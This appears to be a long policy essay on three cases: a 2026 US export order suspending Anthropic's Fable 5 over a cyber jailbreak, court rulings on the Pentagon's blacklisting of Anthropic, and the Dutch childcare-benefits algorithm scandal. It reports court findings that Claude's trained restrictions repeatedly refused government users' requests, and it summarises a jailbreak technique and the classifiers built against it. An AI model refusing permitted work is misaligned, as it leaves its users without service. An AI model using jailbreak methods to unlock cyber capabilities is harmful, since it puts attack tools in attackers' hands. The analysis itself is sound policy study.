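Former AI adviser David Sacks gave the government's account in a post on X the day after the order. Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026) reports his claim that the administration asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused. Sacks said the administration then acted reluctantly, and in his view the jailbreak made a cyberweapon usable.

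If that was right, waiting would have been dangerous, because a jailbreak can spread online within hours and a public rule takes months to write. Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* also tied the order to fears that a Chinese organization had gained access to Mythos and might copy it by distillation.

Anthropic disputed the danger. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described the technique as essentially asking the model to read particular code and fix any flaws. Anthropic later tested other models on the examples in Amazon's report, and many less capable ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, found the same flaws. In one case, Fable 5 had also written code to demonstrate an attack. Every model Anthropic tested could do the same, including its much weaker Haiku 4.5.

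These tests are strong evidence that Amazon's examples gave attackers nothing new, but weaker evidence about what else the same technique might have unlocked. Anthropic also had an obvious stake in the result, and the government has not published its own assessment for comparison.

A rough calculation shows why the comparison with other models matters so much. A shutdown is worthwhile if

*p × D > C*,

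where *p* is the chance that it prevents a serious attack, *D* is the damage the attack would do and *C* is the cost of the shutdown. Suppose that the damage would be $10 billion. The 19-day shutdown in the earlier example costs $190 million. Preventing the attack is then worth that price if *p* is above 1.9 percent, so officials could reasonably act on quite thin evidence. But if an attacker could do the same thing with GPT-5.5, turning off Fable 5 prevents almost nothing and *p* is close to zero.

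Besides causing lost sales, the order took the models away from organizations that used them to find and repair their own security flaws. CEPA, a think tank, argues that the order hurt these defenders. CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma* warns that overly strict controls push foreign buyers toward other countries' technology, even if it is worse.

The case for speed is strongest on the first day, when officials have to guess at *p*. Government and company experts met the following week to examine the evidence. After that, keeping the models offline required a better justification than the initial warning, but the order had no expiration date to make officials provide one.

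### The suspicion of a political motive

Anthropic was already in conflict with the administration, which had labelled it a supply-chain risk in February. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth welcomed the export order, writing that "every passing day proves" the Pentagon had been right to expel the company. Rozenshtein added that the government reportedly had no plans to impose similar controls on other models with comparable cyber capabilities. Sacks denied that the order was connected to the Pentagon dispute.

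Some facts support him. The warning came from Amazon, which stood to lose money if Anthropic suffered, so officials did not invent it. Two weeks later, the government also asked OpenAI to restrict the launch of GPT-5.6. But it had given Anthropic an order backed by criminal penalties, not just a request. The difference could reflect hostility, or simply Anthropic's refusal to withdraw Fable 5 when officials first asked.

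As with the FTC's subpoenas, the best evidence of retaliation would be unequal treatment. Four House members, two from each party, asked Lutnick about this on June 18 in a letter with twelve questions, published as Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the “Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Their questions included whether other available models had the same capability, whether the department had tested them, and who had prepared the technical evidence. Without public answers, outsiders cannot tell whether the order was justified or retaliatory.

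### What Anthropic agreed to

Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 percent of the time. It also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming. Anthropic says researchers at CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body, examined both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If the researchers thought this of the old safeguards, it is harder to see why the department had to take Fable 5 offline.

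Lutnick attached conditions when he lifted the controls. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, lists three from a letter that Reuters had seen:

- Anthropic will proactively detect and address security risks.
- It will work with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models.
- It will report malicious activity to the government.

Anthropic promised to give government partners early access to models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security, along with their safeguards, and to assign technical staff to help with the testing. It also promised to tell officials about serious jailbreaks and provide computing power for government research.

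These terms cover models that Anthropic has not yet built, so they go well beyond the flaw that led to the order. Lutnick said that he could reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or the company broke its commitments. Executive Order 14409 had made pre-release testing voluntary earlier that month, but Anthropic now risks losing its products if it stops cooperating. Early access could still make the public safer, because government testers may find a jailbreak before anyone outside does.

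Anthropic is also working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a common way to rate jailbreaks. The draft has four criteria: how much the jailbreak adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easily others could find it. Such a scale would give officials a published standard for deciding when to step in. But the companies writing it would benefit from a high threshold, so the government should test the scale before relying on it.

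### Who could have stopped the order

The Commerce Department could shut down a product used around the world with fewer approvals than it needs to license a single shipment. Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs its Bureau of Industry and Security, appeared before the House Foreign Affairs Committee on July 14. His prepared testimony, *FY27 BIS Budget* (Kessler, 2026), asked for more enforcement money and did not mention the Anthropic order, but members questioned him about it. According to S&P Global (2026), he answered that the order had not gone through a review by other departments and did not need one. An ordinary export license application goes to the State, Defense and Energy departments.

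Kessler was describing the normal practice for "is informed" letters. That practice may be enough for the provision on military intelligence, but it does not resolve the objection to Lutnick's other legal ground, section 4817. That section gave him no power over such models unless officials had already identified them through the process it requires.

Kessler declined to confirm that Jassy had contacted the White House. He said the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks. When members asked whether his bureau had done the evaluation, he said that work belonged to another part of the department and named CAISI.

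Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Appeals and Judicial Review*, a company can appeal the bureau's actions to the under secretary, whose decision is final. The action stays in force during the appeal unless he suspends it. If these rules covered Lutnick's letter at all, Under Secretary Kessler would have had to overrule his own superior to grant an appeal.

Courts also have limited power over export-control decisions. The U.S. Code exempts these decisions from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, the law that people normally use to challenge federal agencies. A challenger can still argue that officials exceeded their powers or violated the Constitution, but it is much harder to win by arguing that a decision was unreasonable. The government may also show classified evidence to the judge without showing it to the challenger.

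Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer and legal technology company with employees in Canada, sued anyway on June 23, asking a federal court in Washington to cancel the order. It argued that the department had exceeded its authority under the 2018 act, and that Fable 5 and its answers were "informational materials," a category that includes books and films and that Congress has protected from some trade restrictions. The Harvard essay treats this protection as absent from the export regulations, but section 4817 refers to it expressly, so the protection could have limited one of Lutnick's two grounds.

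Legion dropped the case after its access returned, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, published by Spencer Fane, the firm that represented Legion. The order's quick withdrawal reduced the harm to customers but left the department free to use the same legal theory again.

The remaining check is Congress, where Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, complained at the hearing that officials increasingly made policy through private letters to single companies. Ami Bera, a California Democrat, asked whether the government could compel the next developer to come forward. Kessler replied that companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the path set out in the executive order. His answer supports Conner's charge that the voluntary process is not really optional.

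Congress also has leverage, because Kessler wants to raise his enforcement budget from $122 million to $301 million. Keith Self, a Texas Republican, asked whether lawmakers should examine the bureau's policies rather than fund more enforcement. Congress could do both by making the money conditional on public rules for AI models. Mayer Brown, like De Mooy, favors published technical limits. It suggests adding models that exceed them to an existing temporary category on the export list.

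A public list would still leave officials to choose between a ban and no action. Rasser (2026) argues in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* that the United States lacks proportionate remedies for flaws in AI models. Anthropic itself had called for a law that lets the government block unsafe models through a fair and transparent process. Such a law could also let officials order a company to fix a particular flaw by a deadline, with written reasons and a quick appeal to a judge. Sacks says that officials asked Anthropic to fix Fable 5 and it refused. With the power to order a fix, they could have made that request binding without cutting off every user.

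## Two courts on the Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic

The administration first moved against Anthropic in February 2026, when the company refused to let the Pentagon use its model Claude for every lawful purpose. President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth barred military contractors from dealing with the company. He also designated it a supply-chain risk under two laws, formally finding that its products endanger government systems. Anthropic sued in two courts. In August a federal judge in San Francisco ruled against Trump's order, Hegseth's ban and one of the designations. In September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation.

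### "All lawful uses"

The San Francisco judgment, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), describes the dispute in detail. US defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms for the Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. They always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which an AI system selects and fires on targets by itself.

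The department worked under these terms for two years. It gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it signed a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. That fall, while discussing a new platform, GenAI.mil, it asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses." Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the two prohibitions.

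Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued the point by email with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, from December until early March. Amodei wrote that Claude could not yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably and that a mistake could be grave. On surveillance, Anthropic believed that AI changes what is possible "in ways that existing law was not written to address." It also feared that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended.

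On February 24, Hegseth met Amodei, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable, but gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept his terms. If it refused, he would either designate it a supply-chain risk or invoke the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without restrictions. These threats contradicted each other, since Hegseth would be treating Anthropic as a danger to national security in the first case and as essential to it in the second. Amodei publicly refused on February 26.

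Trump posted his order at 3:47 p.m. the next day, before the deadline. It gave agencies such as the Pentagon six months to phase out Anthropic's products. About an hour later, Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. Hegseth's ban would have barred military contractors from using Claude even for work unrelated to the military.

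Hegseth made the formal designation on March 3, and Anthropic received notice on March 4. That morning, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

### Two statutes and two courts

Hegseth relied on two laws that overlap but differ in wording, procedure and the court that reviews them.

| | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | Defense legislation of 2010 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
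| Source of the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Conduct covered | Sabotaging a system, maliciously adding an unwanted function or otherwise subverting the system | Sabotaging a product, maliciously adding an unwanted function, extracting data or otherwise manipulating the product |
| Notice to the supplier | The statute does not require it in advance | Required in advance, unless an urgent national security interest justifies delay |
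| Court | Federal district court | Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit |

Under both laws, the official must also find that the exclusion is necessary to protect national security and that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available.

A supplier excluded under the 2018 act has 60 days to petition the D.C. Circuit (Hickey 2026, *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination*). The act bars other courts from reviewing the exclusion, so Anthropic could not bring its whole case in one court. On March 9, it filed in the D.C. Circuit and a second court.

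The courts disagreed from the start. On March 26, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco suspended Trump's order, Hegseth's order to contractors and the designation under section 3252. On April 8, the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the designation under section 4713. The appeals judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial interference in military procurement during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

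### Judge Lin's judgment

Lin gave her final judgment on August 27, without a trial, because she found no real dispute about the facts that mattered.

Anthropic mainly argued that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing it for its speech. It had to show that its speech was protected, that the sanctions would deter an ordinary speaker, and that the speech was a substantial reason for the sanctions. Much of the evidence came from the government's own statements. Hegseth had accused the company of "arrogance" and "sanctimonious rhetoric." A four-page memo by Michael, the only analysis behind the designation, listed Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among the reasons the risk had grown.

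The government answered that it would have done the same if Anthropic had refused the contract term quietly. It noted that Amodei had campaigned for AI safety for years and that the sanctions came only after the refusal. This is a fair point, but the timing doesn't show whether the refusal or the criticism prompted the sanctions, because Amodei made both in the same statement. Lin relied on other evidence. The record did not show officials calling Anthropic a supply-chain risk before the dispute became public. The government's lawyers also argued that Anthropic might secretly alter a model whatever contract it had signed, which made it hard to believe that its refusal to sign was decisive. When Lin asked whether the government could end a contract solely to stop criticism of the president, its lawyer would not answer yes or no.

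The due process claim concerned the lack of a hearing. Under the Fifth Amendment, the government must normally give notice and listen to objections before it takes away a legal right. Lin held that Anthropic had lost its right to compete for federal work and its good name, and that no emergency justified acting before a hearing. She thought a hearing would have made a difference, because Michael's memo rested on a mistaken fear that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude in the middle of an operation. Anthropic gave unrebutted evidence that it cannot access, change or shut down a model once the military has deployed it, and that the department tests each new model before use. The government then dropped Michael's argument and claimed instead that a future version might arrive with hidden flaws.

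Lin also found that Hegseth had violated section 3252 itself. She read the statute as aimed at covert attacks, so in her view it does not cover a supplier that openly insists on a contract term. The government conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model. Its remaining argument was that it could not trust a company that asked awkward questions and argued in public.

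The procedure was defective too. Hegseth's letters to congressional committees omitted the discussion of less intrusive measures that the statute requires. The department's rules called for a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael wrote it instead, while he was negotiating with Anthropic. A second official with no stake in the negotiations might have caught his mistake. The government conceded that no statute authorized the ban on contractors.

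Anthropic also argued that the designation was arbitrary, meaning the department had no genuine and reasoned basis for it. Hegseth announced the result on a Friday, Michael wrote the justification on Monday and Hegseth signed the designation on Tuesday. On March 17, Michael declared that Anthropic might well shut off Claude during an operation. In his next declaration, a week later, he discussed only the risk from updates. In April, senior White House officials talked with Amodei about working together on Mythos. Lin concluded that the official reasons appeared to be a pretext.

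On a related claim, she ruled against the Pentagon and eight other agencies, including the Treasury and the State Department, for cutting ties with Anthropic without legal authority. Five other agencies, including NASA, won on this claim because the record did not show that they had reached a final decision.

Anthropic's separation-of-powers claim failed against every defendant. The company argued that neither Congress nor the Constitution had given the president the power to make every agency drop a supplier. Lin replied that Anthropic had mentioned the procurement statutes only in passing, and that a president who exceeds a statute does not necessarily violate the Constitution. She instead stopped agencies from carrying out Trump's order because it was retaliatory and denied Anthropic a hearing. If a president heard the company first and gave a similar order without insults, the order would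 be harder to challenge.

### The D.C. Circuit's ruling

The appeals court, the D.C. Circuit, reached the opposite result on September 25 by two votes to one. In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for himself and Judge Neomi Rao, found "ample support" for the conclusion that Claude posed a risk. Restrictions that Anthropic trains into the model had stopped it more than once from doing what government users asked. A recent dispute over whether the contract allowed the use of Claude in an overseas military operation had also left the department unsure that the model would work when needed. Katsas wrote of "the deeply sobering prospect" that overly constrained models could shut down and cause operations to fail, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

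Under the majority's reading of the statute, this evidence was enough. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), a critique by a technology trade association that had supported Anthropic in court, explains the reasoning. The majority took "manipulate" to mean skillfully arranging, operating or controlling something, and "deny" to mean declining to allow something. Neither definition requires a bad motive, so Anthropic could be a supply-chain risk based only on what it does with Claude.

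The majority also rejected Anthropic's constitutional claims. On due process, it held that the department had notified Anthropic promptly and then given it a fair chance to contest the exclusion. On free speech, it held that the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for supporting AI regulation.

Judge Karen Henderson dissented on the meaning of the statute. She concluded from its wording and history that Congress was concerned with "nefarious actors" who subvert systems by deceptive means. She warned that under the majority's reading, a contractor becomes a threat as soon as it is willing and able to enforce a restriction the department considers unreasonable.

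The majority's one good textual argument is that section 4713 refers to "any person" where the older law refers to "an adversary." But "otherwise manipulate" comes at the end of a list that begins with sabotage and malicious tampering, and a general phrase in that position usually covers similar conduct. The majority's reading is also too broad. If a company licenses mapping software for 500 users and the program locks out the 501st, the company has designed its product to decline a use, which seems to be enough under the majority's definitions. The department would still have to find that exclusion was necessary and that nothing milder would work, but the secretary makes those findings himself, and the majority gave him extra deference on national security. Henderson's reading is better because it gives the statute a limit that the secretary cannot set for himself. It would still leave the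 Pentagon free to stop buying Claude.

The two courts also described Claude differently. Lin emphasized that Anthropic cannot access a model once it is deployed, and that the best-documented refusals, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025, came from the commercial version rather than Claude Gov, the version for national security customers. The majority emphasized that a model keeps its training wherever it is deployed. Both descriptions can be true, since a model may refuse a request without anyone at Anthropic knowing. But every developer trains its models to behave in some ways and not others. At the hearing in May, Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box," according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. That opacity is a reason to test all such models carefully, not only Anthropic's.

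### What remains in force

| Measure | Result in court | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Trump's order that all agencies stop using Anthropic's products | Lin found unlawful retaliation and a denial of due process | Agencies may not carry it out |
| Hegseth's ban on contractors doing any business with Anthropic | Lin found that no statute authorized it | Blocked |
| Designation under section 3252 | Lin found it unconstitutional, contrary to the statute and arbitrary | Struck down |
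| Designation under section 4713 | The D.C. Circuit upheld it | In force |

The Pentagon can therefore keep Claude out of its own systems and out of its contractors' work for it. Contractors may still use Claude for other customers, and civilian agencies may buy it. Lin's judgment does not require any agency to buy Claude, and each may stop doing business with Anthropic by ordinary lawful means.

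The two rulings are compatible on the statutes because the laws use different words, but they largely conflict on free speech, and neither court has to follow the other. Lin was judging a wider set of sanctions, including the ban on contractors, which makes retaliation easier to infer. But she also condemned the section 3252 designation, and Hegseth had based both designations on the same determination.

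Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit on October 13 to rehear the case, either before the same three judges or before the full court. It argues that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The court had not ruled on the request by November 20, when Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) that the full court would take the case. Morse bases this on three major cases since 2018 in which the full court reversed rulings that favored the executive, which is a small sample.

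In California, the government had appealed Lin's March preliminary injunction to the Ninth Circuit. Both sides agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled. An appeal against Lin's final judgment would also go to the Ninth Circuit, and if that court agreed with her, the Supreme Court would have a strong reason to resolve the conflict.

### Who decides how the military uses AI

The case for the Pentagon starts from democratic accountability, since voters can remove a president who misuses the military but not the head of an AI company. Hegseth told Anthropic that the department's other suppliers "would never hold any veto power" over it. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the administration, filed the only outside brief supporting the government in the D.C. Circuit. Thayer (2026) concedes in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling in Anthropic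 PBC* that courts may review national security decisions and that companies may criticize the government or decline its business. He objects to a vendor supplying a critical system while reserving control over lawful uses of it, because commanders then cannot be sure what the system will do.

The problem grows with the number of vendors. Suppose that an operation depends on ten software products, and that each vendor's terms create a 2 percent chance of a dispute at a critical moment. If the disputes are independent, the chance of at least one is

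*1 − 0.98¹⁰ ≈ 18 percent*.

A military planner could reasonably refuse to accept that risk, and so insist on the same broad terms from everyone.

Anthropic accepted part of this argument. Amodei wrote that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions, and he repeatedly offered to help it move to another supplier. The dispute was therefore about what the government may do to a company that refuses its terms. Losing the contract is an ordinary consequence, but the sanctions went much further. The agreement with the Pentagon was worth at most $200 million over two years, whereas Anthropic estimated that the full sanctions would cost it several billion dollars in 2026 alone. Other suppliers would notice losses that large. In Lin's court, 38 people who work in AI warned that the sanctions would discourage professional debate about its dangerous uses.

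An "all lawful uses" standard may also allow some of the uses that worried Anthropic. Many limits on surveillance date from a time when studying millions of people's records would have taken an impossible number of analysts. An AI system could do that work cheaply, even if the law on what officials may collect stayed the same. Officials are also usually the first to judge whether a secret program is lawful.

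Each side is right about a different decision. Elected governments should decide how the military fights, within limits set by a legislature, and a company should be able to withhold its labor and products without facing ruin. The democratic argument supports replacing Anthropic, but not forbidding a caterer to use Claude. It is also weaker when the legislature has not considered the use in question, since that use may be lawful only because nobody has yet written a rule against it.

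### Company terms as a check on government

Contract terms could in theory restrain a government where the law does not. They would be especially useful for military AI, which the EU AI Act largely leaves out. But a company has to know how its model is used to enforce such terms, and Anthropic had almost no way to find out. It could not see what the military asked Claude to do, and it has no access to the risk score that Claude Gov records for each request. The company was also, in Lin's words, "incapable of enforcing" its terms by technical means. If the Pentagon had used Claude to monitor millions of Americans, Anthropic would probably have learned about it from a leak or a newspaper. It could then have complained, refused to renew the contract or perhaps sued for breach.

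In the deterrence model, the chance of detection was close to zero, so even a large penalty for breaking the terms would have had little effect. Asking about a particular use also backfired. An Anthropic executive reportedly questioned the use of Claude in a military operation, in a conversation with a software contractor. Anthropic did nothing to stop that use, and Amodei told the department that the company did not object to it. Michael still treated the question as evidence of Anthropic's hostility in his memo. A supplier that learns from this to stop asking will have no way to enforce its terms.

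Competition weakens the check further. Within hours of the break with Anthropic, its rival OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon. Amodei told his staff in an internal memo that the safeguards in that deal were "safety theater," though he was hardly a neutral judge of a competitor. When several regulators watch one company, a single alert regulator may be enough to stop an abuse. With suppliers it is the other way round, because every one of them must refuse. If five companies could each supply a suitable model, and each had an independent 50 percent chance of refusing a dangerous use, the chance that all five refused would be

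*0.5⁵ ≈ 3 percent*.

Restrictions trained into a model are easier to enforce than contract terms, because they work even when the developer cannot see how the model is being used, but they are also harder to justify. Both sides can read a contract term before they sign, whereas nobody can fully predict when a trained model will refuse, and a mistaken refusal in combat could cost lives. The D.C. Circuit's majority had reason to worry about that. But its ruling may push developers to hide their restrictions, because disclosing a restriction now carries a legal risk that hiding it might avoid.

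The one real effect of Anthropic's terms was to bring the question into the open. The Pentagon had to ask Anthropic to remove two prohibitions, and Anthropic's refusal led to lawsuits that put the Pentagon's internal memos and emails on the public record. That kind of check works only once, when the contract is signed. Enforcing the terms afterwards would require a body with access to classified systems, such as the Pentagon's inspector general or a congressional intelligence committee. Such a body could start with the risk scores that Claude Gov already records.

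## The Dutch childcare benefits scandal and how public bodies exposed it

The Netherlands has the fullest public record of a government misusing an algorithm and of other public bodies uncovering the misuse. From 2013 to 2019, the Dutch tax authority used a self-learning model to choose which applications for childcare benefit its staff should check. In the same years, the authority wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as fraudsters and drove many of them into debt. The facts came out gradually, and the cabinet resigned over them in January 2021. The model caused only part of the harm, and much of the rest came from a harsh law, officials who applied it more harshly than they had to, and judges who let them do so.

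### How the model scored applications

The Dutch state pays part of the childcare costs for parents who work or study, and up to 96 percent for those on low incomes. It pays in advance and settles the exact amount later, so a family that received too much has to repay the excess. The tax authority's benefits office runs the scheme.

The Staatssecretaris van Financiën (2021), the junior finance minister responsible for benefits, described the model in a letter to parliament. Staff built it in 2013 from applications that caseworkers had already judged correct or incorrect. The software calculated statistical links between those judgments and indicators such as income, number of children and the distance between home and childcare. For example, if applications with distances over 10 kilometers contained errors more often, a long distance raised an application's score. Staff kept adding examples,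 including applications the model itself had selected, and the weights changed accordingly.

Each month the model gave every pending application a score from 0 to 1. The average was 0.05, and more than 90 percent scored below 0.2. Caseworkers then checked the highest-scoring applications by hand. A high score meant that the application resembled others in which a caseworker had found a mistake, not necessarily fraud. Under the office's strict rules, even a missing signature could count as a mistake.

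One indicator was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality, and not having it raised the score. Staff included it partly because a gang had recently used Bulgarians' names to claim benefits, and partly because they had found more errors in applications from foreigners. A foreigner's right to the benefit depends on living in the country lawfully, so the office had a reason to look at nationality when deciding a claim. But the model did not check whether applicants' residence was lawful. It treated being foreign as a risk in itself, which the data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens) found unnecessary and discriminatory in *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*.

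A second indicator was the age of an applicant's citizen service number, which shows roughly how long an immigrant has lived in the country. In a later letter, the Staatssecretaris van Financiën (2022) acknowledged that this indicator was linked to nationality. According to the letter, caseworkers checked about 79,000 people between 2014 and 2019 after the model selected their childcare or rent benefit for review. Single people, people on low incomes and people without Dutch nationality were overrepresented among them.

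Checking one group more often than another does harm even if both make mistakes at the same rate. Suppose two groups each contain 10,000 families, and 5 percent of the families in each have made a small error. If the office checks 2 percent of one group and 6 percent of the other, choosing at random within each, it will catch about 10 families in the first and 30 in the second. The second group receives three times as many penalties for the same conduct.

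### What happened to a flagged family

A caseworker received the file without the score or the reason for its selection, and could ask the parents for contracts, invoices and proof of payment. New applicants sometimes waited months for their first payment. According to the ministry, families already receiving the benefit kept the old amount while the office held back any increase. But Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) says that selection led to an immediate suspension of payments.

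Parents faced a greater danger if the caseworker found a fault. Until late 2019 the office took an "all-or-nothing" approach: parents who had failed to pay a small part of their own contribution lost the whole year's benefit. For example, a family whose childcare cost €15,000 a year would receive €14,400 at the 96 percent rate and have to pay €600 itself. If it paid only €300, it would have spent €14,700 on childcare, and 96 percent of that is €14,112. A proportional rule would make the family repay the €288 difference, but under the all-or-nothing approach it would have to repay the full €14,400.

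Families could normally ask for a payment plan that fitted their income. The tax authority refused one if it thought the debt arose from "intent or gross negligence," and then demanded the whole sum in 24 equal installments, which came to €600 a month in this example. If a family fell behind, the authority could seize their car or force the sale of their home. It gave this label to between 25,000 and 35,000 people from 2012 to 2019. In a later sample, the label was unjustified in 94 percent of cases. In February 2016 an official proposed applying the label automatically to anyone who owed more than €3,000, to clear a backlog of 7,000 requests.

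Poorer families suffered most because they had received the largest benefits. Amnesty International records evictions, unemployment, illness and divorce among the consequences.

### Separating the model's harm from the rest

| Harm | Main cause |
|---|---|
| More checks on poor, single and foreign applicants | The model's indicators, including nationality |
| Months of waiting for a first payment | Selection by the model, followed by slow manual checks |
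| Repaying a year's benefit because of a small error | Officials' strict reading of the law, which the courts upheld |
| No affordable payment plan | Officials' careless use of the "intent or gross negligence" label |
| Whole groups of families losing benefits at once | Fraud investigators' suspicion of a childcare provider |

Parlementaire ondervragingscommissie Kinderopvangtoeslag's *Ongekend onrecht* (2020), the report of a parliamentary inquiry, shows that the law did not require the all-or-nothing approach. In 2009 the state's lawyer told the benefits office that it could set a lower benefit and should judge each case individually. He called the stricter reading only arguable, but the office chose it. However, the law lacked a hardship clause, which would have let officials depart from the rules when they caused unintended suffering. The cabinet had rejected such a clause in 2004, arguing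 that exceptions would slow down a system that had to work like a machine.

From 2013 the benefits office received €25 million a year for extra checks on condition that it recovered the cost by reducing unjustified payments, which gave managers another reason to find faults.

Under a proportional rule, most selected families would have faced some paperwork and a delay. The discrimination would still have been wrong, but it would have ruined far fewer people. The causes cannot be separated completely, because officials also passed the model's scores to fraud teams. In December 2021, the ministry denied any such link between the model and the group investigations, but it corrected itself four months later.

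### The ombudsman, the press and parliament

The National Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against public bodies, produced the first thorough account after a lawyer complained in February 2016 about slow decisions on her clients' objections. *Geen powerplay maar fair play* (Van den Berg, Alhadjri and Mulder, 2017), the ombudsman's report of August 9, 2017, found that the benefits office had cut off about 232 families because they all used the same childminding agency. In November 2013 inspectors had visited twenty of the agency's childminders, found gaps in the records of many of them and advised the office to question the parents individually. The office instead stopped every family's benefit before asking for evidence.

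The office's letters did not say which documents were missing, so parents could hardly argue against them. Parents filed 390 objections, and the office missed the legal deadline on 41 percent of them, by an average of 18 months. The ombudsman recommended an apology and compensation but could not order either. Within a month Eric Wiebes, the junior minister answering for the government, told parliament there was no sign that the families had suffered unnecessary harm, an answer he later called idiotic.

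Members of parliament kept asking questions, and one told the Tweede Kamer, the lower house, during its 2018–19 session that it had taken five years and six sets of written questions to get an apology. Questions from journalists at the newspaper *Trouw* and the broadcaster RTL Nieuws made officials re-examine the evidence against the agency. On June 4, 2019, Wiebes's successor, Menno Snel, learned how weak that evidence was. He then accepted that the families deserved compensation, but waited for an outside committee's advice. Most of them received the money by Christmas. Pressure from parliament also led him to suspend forced collection from other families that November.

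Parliament opened a short inquiry in July 2020. The inquiry could demand documents and question ministers and senior officials under oath, which ordinary parliamentary questions do not allow. Its report of December 17 blamed all three branches of the state: parliament and the cabinet for passing a merciless law, officials for carrying it out as a mass process, and the administrative courts for neglecting their duty to protect individuals. The inquiry did not examine the use of nationality in risk profiles because its terms of reference excluded it.

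Prime Minister Mark Rutte's cabinet resigned on January 15, 2021. This was a limited sanction, since an election was already due in March. Rutte's party won it, and he remained prime minister.

### The data protection authority

The Dutch data protection authority investigated the benefits office's use of nationality, which the inquiry left out. In April 2017, it received a tip that the office recorded second nationalities and used nationality to choose whom to check. The tax authority denied both claims that July. The office's director admitted that the denial had been wrong or incomplete when investigators arrived in April 2019 with the power to demand documents and open the office's computer systems.

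In July 2020, the Dutch Data Protection Authority reported three violations by the tax office. The office had kept unneeded data on Dutch citizens' second nationalities, used nationality in its risk model, and used nationality to search for organized fraud. The authority fined the finance ministry €2.75 million for these violations in late 2021, and another €3.7 million in April 2022 over a separate blacklist of suspected fraudsters.

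The fines total about 0.05 percent of the €12 billion that compensation may cost, and the ministry paid them with public money. The investigation mattered more than the fines because it established facts that the tax authority had denied.

### Two courts and two kinds of lawsuit

The Council of State, the highest court for these disputes, upheld the recovery of a full year's benefit in December 2012. It kept doing so until October 23, 2019, when it ruled that the law allowed for proportionality. In 2021 it reviewed its own record, admitted that it had kept to its strict interpretation too long and apologized. In 2004, a separate division of the Council that advises on bills had recommended the hardship clause that the cabinet rejected.

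The District Court of The Hague acted faster against another system, System Risk Indication (SyRI), which let public bodies combine records on taxes, benefits, work and housing to pick out people who might be committing welfare fraud. Civil rights groups and a trade union federation sued in 2018. The government would not disclose how the model worked. On February 5, 2020, the court ruled that the legislation behind SyRI violated the right to private life under the European Convention on Human Rights, because nobody could adequately verify what the system did. The government stopped using SyRI and did not appeal.

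The difference lay partly in what the plaintiffs asked the judges to decide. A parent challenged one recovery of benefits, so the court looked at that family's invoices and the benefits law. The groups challenged SyRI as a whole, so they did not have to find someone it had wrongly flagged. Secrecy therefore counted against the government in the SyRI case, but in the benefits cases it mostly hurt the parents.

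### Why correction took so long

| Problem | Early warning | Correction | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| All-or-nothing recoveries | Late 2012, when officials warned a junior minister of the harsh effects | October to December 2019 | About 7 years |
| Nationality in the risk model | 2013, when the deputy ombudsman questioned it | October 2018 for childcare benefit | About 5 years |
| Treatment of the agency's families | March 2017, when an in-house legal adviser recommended compensation | November to December 2019 | About 2 years and 8 months |

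The office's staff removed nationality from the model because it no longer improved the predictions, not because a watchdog forced them to. In 2013 the deputy ombudsman had accepted that the rules were not discriminatory in design, but warned that they could be in practice. Checking this would have required data on whom the model selected, and the office did not properly analyze the model's results until late 2019.

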